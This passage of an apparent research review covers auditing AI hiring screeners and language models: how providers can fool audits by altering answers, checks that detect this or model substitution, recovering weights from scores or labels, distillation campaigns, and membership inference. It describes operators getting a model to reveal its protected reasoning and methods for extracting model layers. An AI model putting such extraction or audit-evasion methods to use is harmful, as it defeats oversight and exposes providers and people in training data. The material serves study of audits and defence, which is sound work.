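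More verification queries help, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. For a 95% chance of catching two changes, the auditor would need known answers for about 310 of the 400 applicants, and could then estimate the gap from those answers alone. (The formula is accurate only when k is small compared with n, so this figure comes from an exact count.)

Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could also get the known answers from crowdworkers. This works for tasks such as spotting hate speech, where people mostly agree, but an auditor can't tell from a crowdworker's opinion of a job applicant what the screener would have decided.

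A mismatch doesn't prove deceit either, because the company may have updated the screener between the two queries, or it may alter some answers to deter copying. A language model can also give different answers to the same query by chance.

### Which checks need the provider's help

Several methods are more likely than a handful of verification queries to reveal that the auditor and users are getting different answers. All of them require the provider to answer queries, and some require more than that.

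| Check | What the auditor needs | What else the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Verification queries | Answers that an ordinary customer received | Nothing |
| Comparing the API with the public site | A site that shows related information | Nothing |
| Comparing answers with outside knowledge | A private set of cases with correct answers | Nothing |
| Hiding the audit set in a larger one | A large pool of test cases | Answer the whole pool and run special software |
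| Checking which model is answering | The model's weights, or a trusted source of its answers | Nothing, if the auditor already has one of these |
| Covering later updates | A list or description of permitted models | Declare it in advance and keep to it |

### Comparing the API with the public site

Auditors can use the service as ordinary customers and compare the results with what the official interface returns. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) analyses this approach for a platform that has both an API for regulators and a public website. The auditor collects data from the website, often with bots that imitate human visitors, then works out what the API should return and checks whether it does. The method assumes that the platform manipulates only the API, and that the auditor knows how the two sources relate.

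The researchers simulated a video platform with 1,000 creators. Its API gave each creator's popularity and earnings, and its website gave the views and rate of pay for each video, so an auditor could add up a creator's videos and check the total against the API. The simulated platform paid a third of the creators $0.10 a view and the rest $0.01. The fairness rule required the more popular of any two creators to earn more at least 80% of the time. The true figure was 77.6%, and the auditor got the same figure from the website alone.

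This illustrates the study's main theorem, which is that an auditor can fully verify an API only if the website alone contains enough information to do the audit. If the API provides information that nobody can get elsewhere, the auditor has to trust that information.

Most real cases fall in between. Websites limit how fast a visitor can collect data, and many block bots. The auditor can use the API for most queries and the website for some spot checks. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also simulated this, looking for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries between measuring bias and catching manipulation.

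The hiring screener has no public site, but an employer's account would serve the same purpose. The auditor could submit identical applicants through that account and its own, and compare the results. If an employer lent its account for all 770 queries of a full audit, the auditor would not need its own.

### Comparing the answers with outside knowledge

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for auditors who cannot see the answers ordinary users receive. The auditor collects a private set of cases with known correct answers and submits them to the system. The auditor then compares selection rates between groups, as usual, and also counts the wrong answers. A provider that changes answers to equalise selection rates will usually make some of them wrong, so an unexpectedly high error rate suggests manipulation.

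The set has to be private because a provider that knows it can always find answers that pass both tests. The researchers assume that a model could be both fair and accurate enough to pass, so the provider can return that model's answers. A well-known public dataset is therefore a poor choice. The test is also useless if the correct answers have no gap between groups, because a provider that equalises its answers may then move them closer to the truth.

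Even with a private audit set, the provider can change some answers without being caught, because the auditor has to allow for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the auditor accepts an error rate of up to 20%, and the provider's real model is wrong 15% of the time. The provider can change another 5% of its answers without failing the accuracy test. With 400 applicants in two equal groups, that is 20 answers, enough to hide a gap of ten percentage points. With 4,000 applicants, the provider can change 200 answers and hide the same gap, so a bigger audit set does not necessarily help.

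Researchers trained models to predict employment from US census data and to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. A dishonest provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, often the model's entire gap. The researchers then increased the audit set from 100 cases to 5,000, using the error rate of the best model they could train as the limit. For recognising smiles, the amount a provider could hide fell towards zero, because the task is easy and good models all have similar error rates. In the other cases, a provider could still hide some unfairness even with the largest audit set.

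This method is harder to use for hiring because nobody knows how well most rejected applicants would have done the job. It would work better for a content filter, where an auditor can collect posts that clearly should or should not be removed. Access to a model's internals can also help an auditor detect manipulation, but this method needs only the model's answers.

### Hiding the audit set in a larger one

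Godinot and colleagues designed an audit in which the provider does not know which of its answers the auditor will read. It has three steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of test cases, and the provider records its model's answer to every one. It also sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the whole table of answers, so that it cannot alter the table later without the auditor noticing.
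2. The auditor picks a random sample from the pool and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of reading an entry in a database without revealing which one.
3. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample as usual.

In the simplest form of private information retrieval, an auditor who wants to read answer 57 sends an encrypted list with a one in position 57 and zeros everywhere else. The provider's server multiplies each answer by the matching entry and adds up the results, all without decrypting anything. Every answer except number 57 contributes zero, so the auditor decrypts the total and gets answer 57. One retrieval from a 128-kilobyte table, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a thousandth of a second.

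The provider does not have to change its model, and the auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a provider worried about copying. But the provider must answer the whole pool and run the protocol, so Godinot and colleagues assume a regulator can compel it to.

They calculated how well this would work on several datasets, assuming that the provider wants to hide half of its gap and recognises one in five verification queries. One dataset was COMPAS, records of US defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. The pool had 2,778 people, the auditor sampled half of them, and the racial gap was 16.4 points. In an ordinary audit, the provider would have to change 39 answers, and an auditor with 20 verification queries would catch it 36.5% of the time. With the hidden sample, the provider would have to change 156 answers, and the auditor would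 catch it 60.1% of the time. With 50 verification queries, the auditor would catch it 67.9% of the time in an ordinary audit and 90.0% with the hidden sample.

The improvement comes from the provider's uncertainty about which sample the auditor will draw. The larger pool alone does not produce it, because the detection formula depends on the share of answers the provider changes, not the number. If the provider hid only half of the gap across the whole pool, it would fail on about half of random samples. The calculation therefore assumes that it avoids this risk by hiding the whole gap. A provider willing to accept an even chance of failing could change only 78 answers, and would be no easier to catch than in an ordinary audit.

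The method also does badly when one group is small. In a set of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the pool, 20 verification queries would catch the provider 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% in an ordinary audit.

The digest stops the provider from changing its answers later, but does not show that they came from the model that users get. The provider knows the whole pool and could answer all of it with a fairer model, so the auditor still depends on the verification queries. Cryptographic proofs that tie each answer to a particular model would solve this problem, but would require more of the provider.

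### Spreading the audit across many organisations

Another way to avoid recognition is to have organisations send queries based on data they already hold, so that the audit looks like ordinary use. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that employers, hospitals or charities each query a language model with cases from their own files. Each organisation shares only four totals: the number of people it submitted from each of two groups, and the number in each group who got a favourable answer. Adding up these totals gives the same gap in favourable-answer rates as a single large audit, without any organisation having to reveal its files. The method assumes that the provider cannot tell these queries from normal traffic.

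A participant might secretly work for the provider and report false totals. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors and a true gap of 23 points, two dishonest auditors were enough to make the model look fair.

Biswas and colleagues therefore have every auditor report in small instalments. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same files, so its results stay fairly steady. A dishonest one has to keep adjusting its totals to cancel out the others, and the honest auditors give less weight to anyone whose totals shift like this. In tests with two language models, this cut the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, a model with a moderate or large gap never passed as fair. A model close to the limit was harder to judge, because a small error can change the verdict. The researchers assumed that dishonest auditors do not coordinate with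 one another, but a determined provider might well arrange for them to do so.

### Checking which model is answering

An auditor may also get genuine answers from the wrong model. This has happened with companies that resell access to other firms' language models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found one reseller charging the official GPT-5 price for answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper open model. An auditor who tested GPT-5 for bias through that reseller would have published results about a different model.

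A reseller can also swap the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. It can distort a bias audit even when few requests are swapped. If the named model has no gap but a tenth of requests go to a model with a 30-point gap, the auditor will measure a three-point gap.

The basic check is to send the same questions to the API and a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this with only text samples from each. *DiFR* (2025) describes another approach, which compares one answer from the API with about 100 from a copy that the auditor runs. If both come from the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others, so a run of unusually high or low ranks suggests a different model.

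Both methods can confuse a substituted model with the named model run by an honest provider at unusual settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to tell the two apart. The auditor runs the named model and measures how surprising each of the API's answers would be if that model had written it. Settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, tend to raise or lower this measure for all the answers. The auditor corrects for this shift and then counts the answers that are still far too surprising, since these probably came from another model.

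The researchers tested this on 26 honest services running one of two open models. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every service. They also simulated services that secretly answered 10% of requests with a different model. The test caught these at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings.

The test was worst at detecting an earlier release of the same model. In one combination, it never detected the old release when a service used it for 10% of requests, even with 400 requests. This matters for bias audits because an outdated version is one of the likelier substitutes, and two releases of the same model can have quite different gaps.

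This check needs the model's weights, so it works only for open models or with the developer's help. For closed models, *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's API with the developer's official API, using questions near the limits of the model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons with no substitution. With so few of those comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. Because the method uses the official API as its standard, it cannot show whether the developer gives auditors a different model from everyone else. An auditor of the hiring screener has the same problem, because the software company is the only source of the model.

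A model can pass an identity check and still behave differently for different people. *API-TAIL* deliberately ignores differences in settings and hidden instructions, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* does not count a change in how much a model reasons as substitution. Yet a change in instructions alone can greatly affect bias. Karvonen and Marks produced race gaps in hiring models just by adding realistic details about the employer to the prompt.

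### What an audit can guarantee after an update

Suppose the software company passes an audit, then replaces the screener and promises that the new version will give the same answers to everyone in the audit set. Yan and Zhang studied how much such a promise limits the company when the auditor knows the family of models. If the model is a simple weighted sum, enough well-chosen answers nearly determine the formula, so the company could not widen the gap much without breaking its promise. But Le Merrer and Tredan point out that this does not work efficiently for models with very many weights, where the company can keep a few hundred answers fixed while changing most of the others.

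In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) object that the promise prevents nearly all useful updates even where it works, because a model that cannot change its answers to the audit set can hardly change at all. They suggest that the company instead tell the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the current model's gap from its answers, calculates each candidate's gap, and identifies the candidates with the same gap. The company can then switch to any of these without making the gap worse.

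The number of answers the auditor needs grows with the inverse square of the margin of error, but only slowly with the number of candidate models. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by about half. But if the company declares a class of models flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no number of queries is enough.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS and on a student performance dataset. They started with a simple model and allowed a switch to a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 answers, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on the student data. An error of 2.3 points could easily change whether a model passes a five-point limit.

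The method preserves any gap the audit found, so a screener with a ten-point gap would get a list of replacements with ten-point gaps. It is also demanding for the company, which has to let the auditor evaluate models it has not released and then keep to the list. Le Merrer and Tredan argue that anything a provider discloses to help an audit needs legal enforcement behind it, such as a power to inspect data on the provider's servers. Without enforcement, the auditor would have to trust the disclosure instead of the answers.

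Without a declaration of this kind, an audit covers only the version that the auditor tested, and the auditor has to keep checking for changes. With the hiring screener, this takes fairly few queries. If an update changes 1% of decisions, resubmitting 300 earlier applicants gives a 95% chance of finding at least one changed answer. Resubmitting them through an employer's account is safer, since the company could store its old answers and replay them to the auditor. A changed answer shows only that the screener is different, so the auditor has to measure the gap again. New York City requires a bias audit only once a year, which leaves time for many updates between audits.

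## What queries reveal about the weights and abilities

Every answer an auditor collects, including answers to the repeat queries that guard against manipulation, contains some information about the model. An ordinary audit gives the auditor enough to rebuild a small model completely if its answers are detailed, but very little that would help someone copy a large language model.

### What hosting prevents

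Hosting a model keeps people from copying its file, which is the simplest way to take it. If the software company shipped the hiring screener inside an app, the 21 numbers would be on every employer's device. Anyone could unpack the app, which is usually a compressed folder, and look for a file of weights. If the company had written the weights into the program, a decompiler (a tool that turns a finished program into something like its source code) might recover them.

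Companies that ship models often protect them poorly. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 41% of these, the model had no protection. The researchers also tried to extract models from apps that did protect them, for instance by encryption, and succeeded with 66%. Encryption has limited value here because the phone must decrypt the model to run it.

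A hosted model's file stays on the server, so a thief has to break in or get help from an employee. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, gives examples of both in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). An attacker reached OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its models, and a Google employee was convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, which makes them difficult but not impossible to steal, whereas the screener's weights would fit in a text message.

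An auditor who only sends queries does not increase the risk of a break-in. But an outsider might use the answers alone to recover every weight of a small model or some of the weights of a large one, or to train another model to do the same work.

### Recovering a small model from its scores

The screener is easy to recover if its answers include exact scores. Consider a smaller version with only two inputs, years of experience and a test result:

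score = b + w₁ × years + w₂ × test

Suppose three applicants get these scores:

| Years | Test result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 52 |
| 6 | 60 | 55 |
| 5 | 70 | 57 |

One more year of experience adds three points to the score, so w₁ is 3. Ten more test points add five points to the score, so w₂ is 0.5. The first applicant's score includes 15 points for experience and 30 for the test, which leaves 7 for b. Anyone who works out these three numbers can score any applicant without paying the company.

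The full screener has 21 unknown numbers. Each exact score gives one equation, so 21 scores are enough to solve for them, provided that no applicant's profile is a blend of the others'. A varied set of applicants nearly always meets that condition.

The arithmetic is much the same if the screener is a logistic regression, a common type of model that converts the sum, s, into a probability, p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

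This formula also works in reverse, since s = ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, a probability of 0.73 means the sum was about 1. Each probability therefore gives one linear equation, as before.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used queries to copy logistic regressions that they had trained on public datasets. Each copy took 41 queries on average and never more than 113. The copies gave the same decision as the originals on every input the researchers tried, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion.

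"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" also tested copying on Amazon's machine-learning service, using models trained in the researchers' own accounts. Copying a model that predicts people's income took 1,485 queries, two and a half minutes and $0.15. Most of the queries were used to work out how Amazon converted the inputs before applying the weights. The number of queries does not depend on the amount of training data, so a formula based on years of a company's hiring records costs no more to copy than one based on a few hundred records.

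Other kinds of small model take more queries to copy. A decision tree puts each applicant through a series of tests and gives the same answer to everyone who reaches the same end point. Tramèr and colleagues copied a tree for assessing credit risk exactly, with 1,150 queries to the hosting service BigML. The confidence figure in each answer helped because it differed at nearly every end point, and so showed which one an input had reached.

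They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 weights, which predicted people's race from census data. With 1,112 queries, their copy agreed with the original on 98% of real records and 94% of random ones. The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 85% of the people in the dataset are White. With 11,125 queries, agreement was above 99.9% on both kinds of record.

### What this means for an audit that returns scores

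The 770-query audit that can detect the screener's ten-point gap collects almost 37 times as many scores as someone would need to recover the formula. The smaller test, with 80 matched pairs, collects 160 scores, which is also far more than enough.

A matched pair can reveal a weight directly. If an auditor submits two applicants who differ only in months since their last job, and an extra seven months lowers the score by seven points, the auditor has measured how heavily the screener penalises a career break. That is a legitimate question for a bias audit, but the result, minus one point per month, is also one of the screener's 21 weights. With a model this simple, learning exactly how it treats an input means learning that input's weight.

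This affects what the auditor can publish. Researchers often release their test cases and results so others can check their work. An auditor who released 770 invented applicants with their exact scores would in effect be releasing the screener. A rival could run it for free, and applicants could work out which answers to change to get past the cut-off. The auditor could publish the selection rates and the gap without giving away the screener, because a few totals cannot determine 21 numbers.

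But the audit may not add much to the risk that the company's formula is exposed. An employer that rents the screener and sees its scores has enough information to recover the formula after its first 21 or so applicants. The company may forbid this by contract, but it can bind an auditor the same way. The audit creates a new risk mainly when the auditor gets scores and customers see only labels.

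### When the auditor sees only labels

A label gives much less information than a score because it answers at most one yes-or-no question. Specifying 20 numbers to three significant digits would take about 200 labels, even if every query were perfectly chosen.

An outsider who sees only labels also cannot learn the scale of the scores. A second screener that doubled every applicant's distance from the cut-off of 60, so that 63 became 66 and 56 became 52, would select exactly the same people. No number of labels would let the outsider distinguish the two screeners, so the outsider can learn the relative sizes of the weights but not their actual values.

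The relative sizes of the weights are enough to copy a model's decisions. Using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for a near-exact copy of their logistic regressions, 50 times as many as with scores. A copy that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs took 827 queries. The screener has about half as many weights as the average model in that experiment, so copying it would probably take fewer.

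Choosing inputs close to the boundary between the two labels, where each answer is most informative, kept the number of queries down to 827. An auditor who samples applicants at random learns less from each label, but still quite a lot. In an idealised case, where the 20 inputs are independent and normally distributed, standard results on learning such formulas imply that labels for 770 random applicants would be enough to build a copy that disagrees with the screener on only one or two applicants in 100. Withholding scores therefore keeps the exact weights hidden, but does little to stop someone from copying the decisions of a model this simple.

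Neural networks are harder to copy when they return only labels instead of scores. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on small networks, it took an average of 108,200 label-only queries to make a copy that agreed with the original about 99% of the time. With scores, about 5,400 queries produced more than 99.9% agreement.

Since then, cryptographers have looked for ways to recover a network's weights from labels alone, using their methods for breaking ciphers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reported recovering nearly a million weights from a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. "Polynomial time" means the work grows at a manageable rate as the network gets bigger.

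Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that label-only methods sometimes cannot recover a network's weights in polynomial time. In the networks they study, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and these methods learn about a unit by finding inputs at which it switches. Some units are almost always on, and even one of these can block the recovery. Finding inputs at which such a unit switches becomes exponentially harder as the number of layers grows. Ito and colleagues propose getting around this by using information from other layers. Two papers from this summer and autumn, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), continue the search for practical label-only methods.

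These methods need very large numbers of inputs placed precisely on the boundary between two labels, which an ordinary bias audit is unlikely to produce. If the company replaced its 21-number formula with a neural network and returned only labels, an outsider could use the labels for 770 random applicants to build a rough imitation of the network, but not to recover its exact weights.

### Recovering one layer of a language model

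Exact recovery does not work on the large language models behind chatbots. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list several reasons in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. These models are far larger than any network researchers have recovered, they contain components that existing methods cannot handle, and their answers have limited precision. The methods also depend on changing an input by a tiny amount and observing the effect, which is impossible with words.

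Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recovered the last layer of several commercial models. When a language model processes a text, it produces an internal list of numbers, which might be 2,048 long. The last layer turns this list into usually tens of thousands of scores, one for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next.

That difference in length made the recovery possible. A tiny model might have two internal numbers and a vocabulary of five words. Each answer is a list of five scores, but all five depend on the same two numbers. Once an outsider has two sufficiently different answers, every later answer is a mixture of those two. The outsider can learn how many internal numbers the model has by noticing when new answers stop adding information. For an open model with 2,048 internal numbers, this happened after almost exactly 2,048 answers.

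The collected answers also determine the weights of the last layer, but only up to an unknown mixing of the model's internal numbers. An outsider can't recover the mixing because a model that mixed these numbers differently and undid the change in the last layer would give identical answers.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Number of internal values | Cost of finding that number | Cost of recovering the last layer |
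|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five numbers were right. The researchers chose not to recover the last layers of the three newer models, to keep those weights secure, and deleted the data they had taken from ada and babbage.

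The recovery relied on one API feature that reported the probabilities of the most likely next words and another that let customers make chosen words more or less likely. Together, they let an outsider work out scores that the API would not normally show. Both features had ordinary uses, such as keeping a model's answers to a fixed list of options. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities alone would not have been enough, because a version of the method that does not use them also worked in tests, though it took about 15 times as many queries.

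In LLaMA 65B, an open model that Carlini and colleagues used for testing, the last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. Nobody can run the model with only those weights. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of someone extracting this layer, and no obvious way to extract the one before it. A competitor would mainly learn the number of internal values, which gives a rough idea of the model's size, something companies often keep secret.

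A bias audit is very unlikely to leak this information by accident. Recovering ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries with unusual settings, while the race test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used 48,048 queries per model, each requiring only a "yes" or "no" answer.

### Copying abilities by distillation

In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, without needing that model's weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the competitor can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

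Distillation began as a way for companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In the method Google researchers described in 2015, the new model learned from the old one's full set of output probabilities. According to Toner, developers today mostly train on a model's written answers, which any paying customer can collect. She adds that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It replaces or shortens some stages of training, and the developer still has to do the rest.

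The industry separates permitted uses from what Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls adversarial distillation. The forum is an industry body for the leading AI companies. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude:

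| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it reported that the companies reached it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also saw MiniMax switch nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

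OpenAI reported another campaign on 30 September. The operators wanted "protected reasoning", which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes as the model's internal record of how it works through a task. OpenAI hides this record from users, partly because it would help others reproduce the model's abilities. The operators got the model itself to reveal its reasoning, without breaking into any database.

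On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). By 28 July, when the company shut the campaign down, it had counted 15,000 users. OpenAI said people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it published no evidence and told CyberScoop it was withholding further details for security reasons.

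Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory, also in September. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic named. It says the six have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It recommends that American companies watch for suspicious patterns, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share what they learn.

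### How much the copying matters

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. That is not strong evidence, because scale shows how much effort a company made, not how much its models improved. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The list may cover later updates to DeepSeek's models, but the advisory does not explain the discrepancy.

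Toner told the Senate in April that the public evidence did not show how much distillation had helped Chinese developers. She thought it had helped them somewhat but was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up, and she warned against assuming that their progress came only from theft. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies in Anthropic's figures, yet its models are among China's most powerful. The comparison is limited because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, and DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models.

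### Whether distillation is theft

Some people call these campaigns theft. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributes part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation of U.S. frontier models". The article urges the US government to respond in stages, using its existing legal powers. A bill in Congress is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

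Sokhansanj argues that the label does not fit any of the main kinds of intellectual property. Copyright could protect a model's code, but distillation does not copy the code, and text written by an AI has no human author to hold the copyright. The AI companies have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents. Trade-secret law also fits poorly, because anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers.

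Sokhansanj discusses one case that could help the companies. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of life-insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could get each quote, but the defendants had allegedly collected enough of the underlying database to compete with its owner. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not apply to distillation, because it concerned a database and copied code. It is more similar to collecting enough scores to rebuild the hiring screener. The consumer group that tested Upstart collected only 26 loan quotes, far fewer than rebuilding a model would take.

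Sokhansanj also wrote in July that the trade-secret argument would be different if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. OpenAI's report two months later described an operation that did obtain protected reasoning. By his argument, OpenAI would have a better claim against those operators than Anthropic would against a company that had collected only ordinary answers. He also argues that users who create false accounts to get around a ban may break computer-access law, even though merely violating a provider's terms generally does not.

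Another critic, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, objects to the word "distillation" in these accusations. His *The distillation panic*, published by Interconnects, says the technique is standard throughout the industry, and that the offence is getting round an API's limits, which people should call "jailbreaking or abuse". Lambert notes that when a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." Lambert fears that rules against distillation would mainly hurt academics and small companies, which rely on it and on open models from China. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that there was a technical solution, though his company has also asked the government to act.

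Whether distillation is theft matters to auditors too. If courts or legislators decided that a model's answers belong to the provider, an auditor who stored and analysed thousands of them without permission could face the same claim as a competitor who distilled the model. A rule against fraudulent accounts and ban evasion would not affect most auditors, though it might still apply to those who use false identities to avoid recognition.

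### How an audit compares

The number of queries is a poor guide to what an outsider can take:

| What the outsider obtains | Queries | Compared with a 770-query audit |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight of the screener, from exact scores | 21 | One thirty-seventh |
| A 99% copy of a simple formula, from labels (Tramèr and colleagues) | 827 on average | About the same |
| The last layer of ada (Carlini and colleagues) | Up to 20 million | Up to 26,000 times as many |
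| Training material from Claude (Anthropic) | Over 16 million | Over 20,000 times as many |

Some audits are much larger than 770 queries. The race test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used about 673,000 queries across 14 models, more than four times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. But each answer was a "yes" or a "no", so the 48,048 answers from any one model contain at most six kilobytes of information. A competitor could use them to imitate how the model chooses interview candidates, but not to copy its ability to write software.

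Audits that ask for explanations collect more text. Karvonen and Marks's hiring test needed at least 888 queries per model, and 500-word answers would have produced about 444,000 words. But the US agencies describe campaigns that took billions of tokens. The auditor's answers would also all concern the same 111 CVs, making them much less useful for training than answers to a wide range of difficult tasks.

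Hidden reasoning is an exception, because auditors and distillers may both want it. An auditor might want to check whether a model used an applicant's race, while a competitor could train a model on the same record. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, treats protecting exact reasoning records as a matter of safety as well as competition, so OpenAI is unlikely to show them to auditors through an ordinary API.

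For most other bias tests of large models, the risk of distillation is a weak reason to refuse access. Toner argues more generally that AI companies must not use concerns over intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She notes that the results of safety tests, for instance, overlap very little with the secrets competitors want.

A provider may still mistake an auditor for a distiller. The campaign against Claude averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and the users OpenAI flagged over two days in July sent about four prompts each. An auditor who sends 770 queries from a single account would be more active than the average account in either campaign, but would collect only a tiny fraction of the material that either campaign did.

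## What queries reveal about training data and the people tested

Queries can reveal information about the model, the people in its training data, and the people in the audit set, whose details the auditor submits as test cases.

### Memorisation

Much of what a model learns in training is general, for example that applicants with more experience tend to do better. But a model with enough weights can also reduce its errors by fitting particular records, including their oddities, which researchers call memorisation. A language model that has memorised a passage may repeat it word for word. A model that returns probabilities tends to be more confident about records it was trained on than about other, similar records.

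The 21-number screener can memorise very little. If the software company trained it on 10,000 past applicants, each of them shifted the weights slightly, but a formula that applies to everybody cannot make an exception for one person. A decision tree can make one if an end point holds a single past applicant, such as a woman with an 11-year career break who became an excellent employee. The tree would then give anyone with her details a 100% chance of success, while giving 55% to people whose breaks were a little shorter. An outsider who knew her details could submit them, see the 100% and suspect that her record was in the training data.

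### Membership inference

Membership inference means using a model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. The outsider has to know the record already, so they learn only whether it was used in training, but that can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with liver disease, an outsider who finds that someone's record was in the training data learns that the person had liver disease.

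The strongest methods compare the model with reference models that the outsider trains, some with the record and some without it. Suppose the reference models trained with the woman's record give her a 90% chance of success on average, and those trained without it give her 70%. If the company's model gives her 88%, its training data probably included her record.

Researchers often measure success by AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher score to a random training record than to a random outside one. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.6 could mean that the method does slightly better than guessing on every record, or that it identifies a few people's records with near-certainty. Researchers therefore also count how many training records the method finds while wrongly flagging very few others. Suppose it examines 1,000 training records and 1,000 outside records, and flags 50 training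 records and one outside record. It has missed 95% of the training records, but 50 of the 51 records it flagged were in the training data.

Training reference models is too expensive for the largest language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, instead trained more than 4,000 smaller ones, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each. When the models went through their training text once, as is common for large models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The method worked better when text was repeated, and one model's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it went through half as much text twice.

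These conditions favoured the outsider, who knew how the target model was built, could read the probabilities it gave to each text, and could train reference models on text from the same source. A customer of a commercial API can sometimes see the probabilities but has none of the other advantages. A billion weights is also small for a language model, so the figures may not carry over to commercial ones. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from any one record weakens as models grow and go through larger datasets fewer times. However, Hayes and colleagues found no steady decline with size. Their models with 85 million and 302 million weights were easier to attack than the one with 10 million.

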